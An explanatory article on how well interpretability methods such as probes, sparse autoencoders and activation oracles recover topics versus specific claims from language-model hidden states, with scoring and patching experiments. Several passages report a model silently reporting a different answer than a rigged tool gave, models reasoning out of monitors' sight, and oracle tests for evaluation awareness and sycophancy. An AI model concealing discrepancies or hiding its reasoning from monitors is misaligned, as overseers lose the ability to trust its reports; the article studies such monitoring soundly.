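# Reading topics and reading propositions from a language model's hidden states

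## Hidden states and the ways of reading them

When a large language model processes a sentence such as "The nurse did not give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday", it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, then revises those lists many times before predicting what comes next. Researchers call these lists hidden states, or activations. While the model runs, they must contain whatever it has computed about the sentence. Much of interpretability research, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tries to extract that information in a form people can use.

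Someone reading the vectors for this sentence could most likely tell that the text concerns medicine, and perhaps also that it concerns a patient's medication and something that did not happen. The particulars (Alvarez, 40 mg, Tuesday) are harder to read. The claim itself, in which the nurse is the one who did not give the medication and Mr Alvarez the one who did not receive it, is harder still. One could also ask whether the model treats the claim as true, whether it treats the whole exchange as a test, and what it is about to do with the information. Current methods are far better at identifying the topic than at answering these questions about the model, partly because of how the vectors are produced.

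### How a model builds its hidden states

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, while a name like Alvarez may take two or three. For each token the model looks up a starting vector in a table that it learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe each layer as two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, that each add something to the vector they receive. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector x after one more layer is

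x(next) = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)).

Each block adds to the vector at a token position without replacing it, so the vector is a running sum of everything written there so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes into it stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position and one layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, takes its examples from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. At one token per word, the nurse sentence would produce 374 hidden states in that model, each a few thousand numbers long.

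The feed-forward blocks work on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. In models that generate text, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones.

In the nurse sentence, the vector at "nurse" therefore cannot reflect the "not", which comes two words later. The vector at "give" can reflect the negation but not the patient, who is mentioned later. "Tuesday" is the first position where a single vector could hold the whole claim, but it need not. That vector only needs to carry information that helps predict the next token or that later positions will use. If predicting the next line requires the dose, attention can retrieve it from the position of "40".

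What a hidden state encodes depends on its layer as well as its position. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than the current token. At the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The layers in between can encode concepts that appear in neither the text nor the answer. The paper's Jacobian lens turns a hidden state into a ranked list of the words that such a state, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. *J-Space* applies the lens to Gemma with a prompt that ends "the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears in the list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, though the prompt doesn't mention spiders. At layer 25, the list shifts to "legs" and "claws".

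### One position, all positions, or one pooled vector

Talk of "reading a model's activations" can refer to any of three objects, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

The smallest unit that can be read is a single hidden state, such as the vector at the token "Tuesday" after layer 20. The model's design fixes the vector's length at a few thousand numbers, however many tokens precede it.

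A method can also read the hidden states of all positions at a given layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes these as a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, so the matrix grows with the text. It gives a reading method much more information than a single hidden state does, since one row belongs to "40" and another to "Tuesday", and in the early layers each token can almost be read directly from its row. Recovering the dose from all eleven rows is therefore less remarkable than recovering it from the last row alone.

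The remaining object is a single vector that represents a whole passage. The crude way to get one is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states over all positions. A text embedding is a more refined version, produced by a model trained to give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors. A search engine can then compare a query's vector with those of its documents. The embedding model is usually not the chat model whose behaviour is of concern. Recovering a sentence from its text embedding therefore shows how much wording a vector of that size can carry, but not what a chat model represents in the middle of a task.

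Reading a model's hidden states at only one position can be misleading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the mismatch. When the researchers traced which internal features had influenced the answer, they found that the model had already computed a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that at the end it attended to this result more strongly than to the tool's output. Someone who inspected only the position of the tool's output would have found a feature for "ends in 92" and missed the number the model reported.

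### The families of methods

The probe is the oldest and simplest tool for reading hidden states. It takes one vector, either a single hidden state or several pooled together, and outputs a label such as "medical" or "not medical". Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply the vector by a matrix of learned weights and turn the result into a probability for each label. To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the language model and fit the probe's weights to the resulting vectors, without changing the language model itself. A probe can assign only the labels its builder chose. Zhang and colleagues caution that a high score shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

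Sparse autoencoders dispense with the labels. They respond to an awkward fact about hidden states, which is that a model seems to represent many more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction of its own that overlaps slightly with the rest. Any single number in the vector then takes part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder takes in a hidden state x and converts it into a much longer list a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, from which it must rebuild an approximation x̂. Training minimises

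‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of the list to zero. What comes out is a handful of active features with their strengths. The features arrive without names. A person or another model has to work out what each one stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Embedding inversion is the attempt to reconstruct a text, word for word, from its embedding. The training data are pairs of texts and their embeddings, which are easy to produce because anyone with access to an embedding model can embed as many texts as they like. Inversion also has a correct answer, so we can check the output against the original text. If the original was "The nurse did not give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday" and the inverter returns "The nurse gave Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday", comparing the two reveals the missing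 "not".

Verbalizers are language models that take in hidden states and write about them in ordinary language. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) groups them by how they are trained. Some methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. They insert the hidden state into a prompt for an existing model, which then continues the text. Others train a model on questions and answers about the text that the hidden states came from. Natural language autoencoders learn by reconstruction.

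The best-known question-answering verbalizers are activation oracles. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start from a copy of the model under study and give it a prompt containing a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. Each placeholder corresponds to one hidden state. Just after the copy's second layer, they scale each hidden state to match the size of the copy's own vector at its placeholder, then add it to that vector. The oracle then answers the question in words. It can take one hidden state or a whole sequence. For the nurse sentence, one could supply the vector at "Tuesday", or all eleven vectors, and ask whether the patient received the dose.

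The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions a model received before a conversation began. Others are yes-or-no questions that Karvonen and colleagues adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the stretch of text that produced the hidden states. This last task needs no human labels and works on any text.

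In a natural language autoencoder, a model called the verbalizer receives one hidden state, with no question, and writes four or five short snippets about it. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the snippets, and training rewards snippets that make this possible.

### Themes and single claims

Natural language autoencoders produce fluent and often specific descriptions, with names and apparent quotations. Yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built them, recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving little weight to individual claims unless these recur over several tokens. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, their verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the right dynasty that the text did not mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats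 the advice and adds that the company tries to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. By the same rule, a mention of a medication record in a description of the vector at "Tuesday" would deserve some trust, but a specific dose would deserve very little.

This is odd, because any current model will answer 40 mg when asked how much Mr Alvarez did not get, so the figure must be somewhere in its hidden states. The figure may sit at another position, in which case no verbalizer could find it in the vector at "Tuesday" and the remedy is to read more positions. Or the vector may contain it and the verbalizer fails to convey it, in which case a better verbalizer would help. Both may be true. The limit to one vector is unlikely to be the full explanation, because activation oracles, which can take in every position, have a similar weakness. *Confidence and Calibration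 of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check.

Themes are enough for a search engine, but they may not be enough for someone who wants to know what a model intends, which is now a practical concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour by its models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators have usually learned this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators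 have to look for it in the hidden states.

Their questions are about specific claims. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" A reply that the hidden state has something to do with testing would not answer this question. There is also no text to check the answer against. Anthropic notes that when its own method invents a detail of the input, the error is easy to catch by checking the input, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch.

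The rigged tool shows why the difference between reading a topic and reading a proposition can matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception and to an incorrect result in the descriptions of Opus 4.6's hidden states, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That inference relies on the absence of such references at earlier tokens, and a few snippets per token can leave a lot out. An investigator still has to decide whether the model planned to deceive or only registered the discrepancy, and the topic is deception in both cases.

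## Topic, gist, detail and proposition

Some researchers who read hidden states grade how well a method recovers the subject of a text, while others grade how well it recovers the text's meaning, names or exact words. They also use terms such as "gist" and "detail" for different things. The table separates six levels of content and applies them to the sentence "The nurse did not give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday".

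| Level | What a reader must recover | In the nurse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject area, chosen from a short list | Medicine |
| Gist | The overall meaning, without the particular facts | A patient missed a dose of medication |
| Entity | Which people, places or things the text mentions | A nurse, Mr Alvarez |
| Detail | A particular name, number, date or attribute | Alvarez, 40 mg, Tuesday |
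| Proposition | A complete claim that can be true or false, with its participants in their roles | That the nurse did not give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday |
| Exact wording | Every word, in order | The sentence itself |

The exact wording is enough to work out the rest of the table, but the other levels do not always imply one another. A method could recover "40 mg" but not whether anyone received it, or recover that a patient missed a dose but not which patient or how much. A proposition also does not depend on particular words, so "On Tuesday Mr Alvarez got no 40 mg dose from the nurse" expresses the same claim.

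A proposition has roles (who did what to whom) and polarity (whether the sentence affirms or denies), which a list of details lacks. "The nurse did not give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday" and "Mr Alvarez did not give the nurse 40 mg on Tuesday" contain the same entities and details, but the roles are swapped. Removing "not" from either sentence also keeps the entities and details the same, but turns the claim into its opposite.

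*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) illustrates how researchers can test for entities and propositions separately. Its texts describe objects in numbered boxes, and its probes all read the hidden state at the last token. For each of 100 possible objects, a "mention" probe predicts whether the text has named the object, while a "state" probe predicts which of seven boxes holds it at the end, if any. In one example, the text names nine objects, and all but one, a jar, are in boxes at the end. The jar's correct mention label is "yes" and its correct state label is "not present", so even perfect mention probes would not show where the jar is.

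None of the six levels includes the model's attitude to a proposition, such as whether it believes that the nurse withheld the dose or is only repeating this from a record.

### Cases near the borders

A single word can be very specific without making a claim. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses a test in which an activation oracle has to name a secret word that a model has learned but never outputs. If the word is "moon", the answer is true or false only as part of the sentence "The secret word is moon", and the question already supplied the rest of that sentence, so the oracle only had to recover a detail. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports 46.6% accuracy on this task, which is evidence about recovering a word but not about reading roles or negation.

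"The patient was not treated" is the reverse case. It has no name, number or date, but it is a complete proposition, and its truth depends on the "not". A method that returned only "patient" and "treatment" would not distinguish the sentence from its denial. The sentence's gist is the same as its proposition, because there are no particular facts to leave out. A gist can be true or false and can contain a negation, so it is more useful to contrast gist not with propositions in general but with *specific* propositions, whose participants and values are filled in.

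The nurse sentence denies one specific event, so it would still be true if the nurse had given Mr Alvarez 20 mg, or had given him the 40 mg on Wednesday, or if a doctor had given it instead. Most people will infer that he missed a dose, which is the gist in the table, but the sentence does not strictly imply this. A verbalizer that produced "the patient was not treated" would get the topic and polarity right but assert something that the text does not.

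A method also has less to recover when the question supplies more of the proposition. "Did the nurse give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday?" contains the whole claim except whether it is true, so the method only has to recover a yes or no. Similarly, asking an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment supplies the possible answers. Such questions make propositions much easier to test, but someone has to think of the right proposition first.

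### Counting the possibilities

One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Choosing among 10 equally likely topics therefore takes about 3.3 bits.

Now take a claim with five slots: one of 1,000 agents, one of 500 actions, one of 1,000 patients (in the grammatical sense, whoever the action is done to), one of 2 polarities and one of 365 dates. The number of bits is

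log₂(1,000 × 500 × 1,000 × 2 × 365) ≈ 38.4.

This corresponds to 365 billion possible claims, so a blind guess at the claim is right one time in 365 billion, compared with one time in ten for the topic. Including the dose, with fifty possible values, would add another 5.6 bits. Three 16-bit numbers could hold the 38 bits, and a hidden state has thousands of numbers. The count therefore describes how much a reader has to get right, and gives no reason to think that the vector is too small.

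In practice, the options are not equally likely, which makes guessing easier. If nine in ten sentences in a medical record are affirmative, polarity carries about 0.47 bits on average instead of 1. A method that always answers "affirmative" is then right 90% of the time but wrong about every negated sentence, including the one about Mr Alvarez.

Errors add up across the slots. If a method reads each of the five correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole claim right

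0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or 33% of the time. To get 80% of whole claims right it would need about 95.6% accuracy on each slot. In practice the errors may not be independent. With the same 80% per slot, the share of fully correct claims could be as high as 80%, if all the errors fall on the same claims, or as low as zero, if every claim has exactly one wrong slot. Accuracy on details therefore does not determine accuracy on propositions, and researchers have to measure the latter directly.

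### Scoring a recovered text

Exact match is the strictest score and gives credit only for a perfect copy. Word overlap is more forgiving. It is usually an F1 score, which for two texts equals twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, apply the same formula to proper nouns and numbers alone. In the nurse sentence these would be Mr, Alvarez, 40 and Tuesday. Here is how four imperfect copies of it would score:

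| Reconstruction | Word overlap | Names and numbers | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse did give Mr Alvarez 40 mg on Tuesday | 0.95 | 1.00 | No, the negation is missing |
| Mr Alvarez did not give the nurse 40 mg on Tuesday | 1.00 | 1.00 | No, the roles are swapped |
| The nurse did not give Mr Alvarez 60 mg on Tuesday | 0.91 | 0.75 | No, the dose is wrong |
| On Tuesday Mr Alvarez got no 40 mg dose from the nurse | 0.70 | 1.00 | Yes |

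None of the four is an exact match. The only one that preserves the claim has the lowest word overlap, and it scores the same on names and numbers as the two that get the polarity or the roles wrong.

To score meaning, researchers usually use another language model as a judge. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a model first writes one gist question and one detail question about each text. A second model, instructed to always give its best guess, answers them from the reconstruction alone. The judge compares each answer with the original text and gives it 0 to 4 points. A wrong value of the right type, such as a different name or date, gets 0.

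Other judges are more lenient. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same two lead authors, reconstructs short passages from the hidden state at the last token. One passage listed people called Rob James, and its reconstruction listed people called Mark Jones. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the reconstruction full marks for preserving entities. Under the 2026 rules, "Mark Jones" would score 0 as an answer to a question about the name.

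The gist and detail labels are inconsistent, as is the marking. One text in the 2026 test set is about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards. The reference answer to its gist question includes the date, the venue and the host, while the answer to its detail question is just "54th". Some other detail questions ask about theme or tone, and Zhao and colleagues did not separately check that each text's two questions were distinct. These problems may partly explain why several methods score higher on detail than on gist in this test set.

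Two measures of meaning can disagree. BERTScore compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors in another model, so a paraphrase can score well. When Zhao and colleagues trained a reconstruction model to do better on gist questions, its gist score rose from 0.25 to 0.36, but its BERTScore fell from 0.42 to 0.35. The choice of judge model seems to matter less. Three of the stronger judges ranked 2,000 answers similarly, with correlations of about 0.88, although all three followed the same marking instructions.

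### Why scores need floors

A score means little until one knows what a method would get without the hidden state. For *Rep2Text*, the researchers estimated this by training a version of their system on hidden states paired with unrelated texts. With the correct pairs, BERTScore was 0.78 and word overlap 0.48, which looks as if meaning survives much better than wording. With unrelated texts the scores were 0.40 and 0.09. Each measure is therefore 0.39 above its own floor. A common correction is

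(score − floor) / (1 − floor),

which is 0 at the floor and 1 for a perfect score. It gives 0.64 for BERTScore and 0.42 for word overlap, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.21. The same paper reports judge scores of 0.86 to 0.92 for topic and 0.64 to 0.75 for entities, but no floor for either. Some of that gap could come from topic being easier to guess or from more generous marking.

Another baseline is the score of a method that sees only the question. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on 250 one-sentence summaries of notes about ten fictitious patients. A model that received only the questions gave the right sex 70% of the time and an age within two years of the right one 20% of the time, but never the right name. A constant answer would score 70% on sex if seven of the ten patients had the same sex. After four rounds of further training, the researchers' own method also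 scored 70% on sex, no better than the model with no access to the hidden state. It got 3% of the names right, slightly above the baseline of 0%.

A method's score is also easier to interpret alongside a ceiling, the score the model gets when it can read the original text. The model's answers about the category of harm in a harmful request scored only 0.85 even with the text, so a method that scores 0.78 on that question is closer to the best possible result than it appears.

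Comparing a method's accuracy with a floor can also make the method look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). The oracle's accuracy was 50%, the level of chance, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question was. They then compared how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" in different cases. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.83, where chance is 0.5. The oracle could separate the cases reasonably well, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was too high.

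A method can also score above both baselines by recovering the input text and answering from that. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) got strong results on a common test without access to the model's internals.

### Gist and facts in the same model

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares how well gist and specific facts can be recovered from the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on web text. Dingeto used ridge probes, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, and corrected their scores so that 0% is chance. From the hidden state at a single position, the probes scored about 6% on specific facts and about 18% on gist. When Dingeto averaged the hidden states over all positions, the gist score rose to about 50%.

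The 6% did not change between layers 16 and 27, or from one position to another, so the choice of layer or position probably does not explain it. It is a limit on what a linear probe recovered from one vector, and the vector may contain more.

As a control, Dingeto scored the probes against hidden states from the wrong document, which should have given chance results. Dingeto first shifted the data by one row and got 0.163, clearly above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from two positions in the same document and so encoded the same facts. Shifting the data by half its length brought the control down to chance.

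The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Dingeto defines gist as the overall meaning of the input, as opposed to its specific facts, but does not list the labels each probe chose from or say how many there were. The number of labels matters even after a correction for chance. Suppose the gist probe chose among 10 options and the fact probe among 1,000. Under the formula above, 18% would mean a raw accuracy of 26%, or 2.6 times the rate of blind guessing, and 6% would mean a raw accuracy of 6.1%, or 61 times that rate. The fact probe would be right far less often than the gist probe, but it would improve on guessing by a much larger factor.

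Based on this result, someone reading single hidden states from this model with a linear probe should expect to get the gist more often than the facts. Dingeto gives an averaged figure for gist (50%) but not for facts, so whether averaging narrows or widens that gap is unknown.

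## What is stored, what can be read and what the model uses

Claims that information is stored, that a probe can read it and that the model uses it each need their own evidence. Suppose a probe recovers the dose from the hidden state at "Tuesday" in the nurse sentence. The dose is then *stored* in that vector, and this probe can *read* it. The model also *uses* that copy of the dose only if later layers depend on it. They may instead ignore it or take the dose from the position of "40", in which case the copy at "Tuesday" has no effect on what the model writes next.

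### Information in the vector

Mutual information gives the claim about storage a precise meaning. Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether a sentence is negated, and V the hidden state. Then

I(Y; V) = H(Y) − H(Y | V),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, before seeing the vector, and H(Y | V) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all sentences are negated, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the vector always lets someone be 90% sure of the answer, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the vector holds about 0.53 bits about negation. The definition assumes an ideal reader who knows exactly how vectors and property are related, so it does not depend on any particular probe.

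The data-processing inequality limits this quantity. A model computes V from the text T and its weights W, and has no other access to the world, so

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; T, W).

Computation can discard or rearrange information about Y but cannot add any. If the nurse's record is wrong and Mr Alvarez did get his dose, no method can discover this from the hidden states unless something in the text or the model's training gives it away. (A verbalizer also has weights of its own, so what it writes may draw on knowledge that the hidden state lacks.)

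*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a model does and whether its answer is correct. The model itself produces either a refusal or a made-up answer, so its hidden states must encode which one it will produce. They need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on facts outside the model. In the paper's tests, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, which was within the noise.

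Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. An encrypted file contains everything the original did, but is useless without the key. The first layer's hidden states, taken over all positions, encode little beyond the tokens. But every later layer is computed from them, so by the data processing inequality they hold at least as much information about any property as the later layers do. A researcher who wants to know what the model has computed therefore has to ask what a simple method can extract from its hidden states.

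### When the probe does the work

A probe's performance gives a lower bound on mutual information. If its average log loss on new examples is L bits, then

I(Y; V) ≥ H(Y) − L.

A probe that scores well therefore proves that the information is in the vector, but a low score doesn't prove anything. Even a probe that scores well may have learned most of the task itself. Suppose the task is to label parts of speech, and the vector at "nurse" only identifies the word. A powerful probe can memorise from its training labels that "nurse" is a noun, and do the same for thousands of other words. It will score well even if the model has never represented parts of speech.

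In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. With the 45 part-of-speech tags they used, "nurse" might always be tag 17 and "give" always tag 3. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They define

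selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

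Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure because the control task gives each word only one label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task is therefore unnatural, and a probe that only memorises does best on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. One reason for such contradictions is that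 the vectors contain the identity of each word, so success on the control task reflects the vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the vectors, so that a probe scores worse if it needs more effort to learn the task.

### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy a hidden state from one run into the same layer of the other. For the nurse sentence, they could run the model on a version without "not", copy the vector at "Tuesday" into the original run, and ask the model whether Mr Alvarez received the dose. If the answer changes from no to yes, something in that vector affects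 the answer.

Steering instead adds a chosen direction d to the hidden state:

x ← x + αd,

where α sets the strength. The direction might be the average difference between the hidden states of affirmative and negated sentences, or come from editing a verbalizer's description and turning it back into a vector. Patching replaces everything in the vector at once, so it does not show which part mattered. Steering is narrower, provided that d really isolates one property.

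Both tests can mislead. A patch may have no effect because the same information is available to the model at another position. Successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but the model may not rely on that direction without steering. Any large enough change will disturb the output, so a fair test should also try random vectors of the same length.

A model can store information that a probe can read but that the model barely uses. Dingeto trained models so that linear probes could read chosen content from a hidden state, and reports that patching this state could change behaviour by as little as 0.003. A monitor could therefore read such content accurately but be of little use for predicting what the model will do.

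### Storage gaps and readout gaps

Dingeto distinguishes two possible reasons why a method fails to recover something: a *storage gap*, where the content is missing from the hidden state, and a *readout gap*, where the content is there but the method does not convey it. When a verbalizer leaves out the 40 mg at "Tuesday", we cannot tell from its description alone which gap is the cause.

Showing a storage gap requires an argument that the hidden state could not have contained the content. Dingeto made this argument for a set of artificial stories, each built by filling the slots of a template at random. A character's name, a place and an object came before the position where the hidden state was read, and an activity and an ending came after it. The model had no access to the later words at that position, and they were chosen at random, so the hidden state held no information about them.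 The verbalizers still confidently stated an activity and an ending, but were right no more often than chance.

A readout gap is easier to show, because it only takes another method that succeeds. In a second set of stories, which take place in a marketplace, probes read some details with 55–72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time.

With ordinary text, the cause is harder to identify. Dingeto concludes that specific facts are mostly absent from the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, because linear probes recovered only about 6% of them. Given the lower bound above, a weak probe cannot establish this, and another result in the same paper is a reason for caution. Dingeto took 316 false claims by a verbalizer and checked whether two reading methods ranked the true value among their top 50 words. At the layer the verbalizer reads, a linear probe did so for 4.7%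 of the claims and the model's own output matrix did so for 0.6%. Near the end of the model, the figures were 6.0% and 10.1%, so the probe missed some facts there that the output matrix recovered.

A probe can also stop working while the information remains in the hidden states. When Dingeto continued to train a model, the accuracy of probes trained earlier fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A simple map from the new hidden states to the old ones made the probes work again, without new labels. Another experiment trained a model to make its hidden states resemble their own reconstructions, and there even newly trained probes failed. That is better evidence that the information was lost, although it could remain in a form that a probe can't read.

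### Do hidden states reveal more than the output?

A model's output matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, is also a reading method, so it can have a readout gap. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They gave the models prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether "are" scored higher than "is". They also trained a linear probe to read from the last hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural.

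After 512 of 143,000 training steps, the probe was right 93% of the time on Pythia-6.9B, while the model's output was right 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000 both had reached 100%. At step 512, the output matrix was still learning to express a distinction that the hidden states already contained. To test this explanation, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. In a comparable test on those models, the early gap between probe and output was larger when the matrix learned more slowly, and the model with the slowest matrix took about twice as many steps to close the gap.

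Some gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's lasted until the end of training, and these are harder to interpret. On questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?", the final Pythia-6.9B scored 63% and the probe 100%, but a probe on the untrained network already scored 86%. An untrained network still gives each number a distinct vector, so a probe can learn from its labels which numbers are large, much as it can memorise parts of speech. The gap is more convincing for Pythia-1B on sentences like "The author that admires the senators likes", where the probe rose from 56% before training to 100%, while the model's output finished at 79%.

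In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fully trained model's hidden states can be used to identify correct answers that the model fails to choose. They fed the model a question with each candidate answer in turn and took the hidden state at the last token. They used fifty labelled examples to compute the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, then scored new candidates by how far their hidden states lay along the direction of that difference.

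On a set of school science questions, the baseline, which used the probability Gemma-2-2B gave to each answer's text, chose correctly 44.4% of the time. The hidden-state direction chose correctly 66.5% of the time. When the researchers instead found a direction by comparing correct answers with no answer at all, it was even more consistent but scored only 27.6%, apparently because it encoded whether there was an answer rather than whether the answer was right.

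Armstrong and colleagues report gains of up to 32.0 points over the baseline on factual benchmarks, across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. But scoring each answer's text separately is only one way to test a model. The model might do better if the prompt listed all the options with letters and the model had to choose a letter. Some of the apparently hidden knowledge could then be knowledge that the model would express if prompted differently.

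The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where the direction scored 72–81% and the baseline 29–40%. However, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (*Judging by the Cover*, 2026) separated TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect answers with substantial accuracy using only six surface features. A direction fitted to fifty examples may have picked up some of the same cues.

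Other comparisons also depend on the task and the baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output raised the AUC for predicting wrong answers by 0.0016 to 0.0596, a mostly small gain. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), by contrast, linear models trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The language models had up to 70 billion parameters, so the result isn't confined to small ones.

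### Patching failed chains of thought

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) make a stronger claim about hidden knowledge in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts. The model got 84.6% right when it reasoned step by step (a chain of thought), and 8.7% when told to give only the final number (the direct prompt). They then copied hidden states, one at a time, from the reasoning run into the last position of the direct prompt and let the model continue.

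At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the 211 on which the written reasoning had failed. Most individual patches did not work, though. In the failed chains, the average success rate was 12.6% and the median 8.1%.

To check whether the content of the vectors mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still produced the correct answer, so most of these successes depended on what the vector contained. But the control does not test the 99.5% figure, which requires only one success per problem and so could be inflated by chance successes. The control left out patches that had originally failed, because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance.

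The number of attempts makes this important. A chain has about 179 tokens on average, and the researchers patched about half of the model's 32 layers, which gives nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. If a random vector produced the right answer once in a thousand attempts, independently each time, 3,000 attempts would succeed at least once on

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of problems. Real attempts on the same problem are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. A fair comparison would give random vectors the same number of attempts.

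The successful vectors also probably did not contain solutions. When a patch led the model to write out full reasoning, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it led to a bare final answer. Patches from the first quarter of a chain worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), and patches from verbs worked better than those from the results of calculations. In one problem, a plane flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the model has to find how many more hours it needs to fly another 2,000 miles. In the original chain, the model reached 5 hours, then wrongly subtracted 3. A patch from the word "Rate", early in the chain, made the model work through the problem again and stop at 5. The vector may have carried the set-up of the problem and a tendency to reason in steps, and the model may have computed the solution only after the patch.

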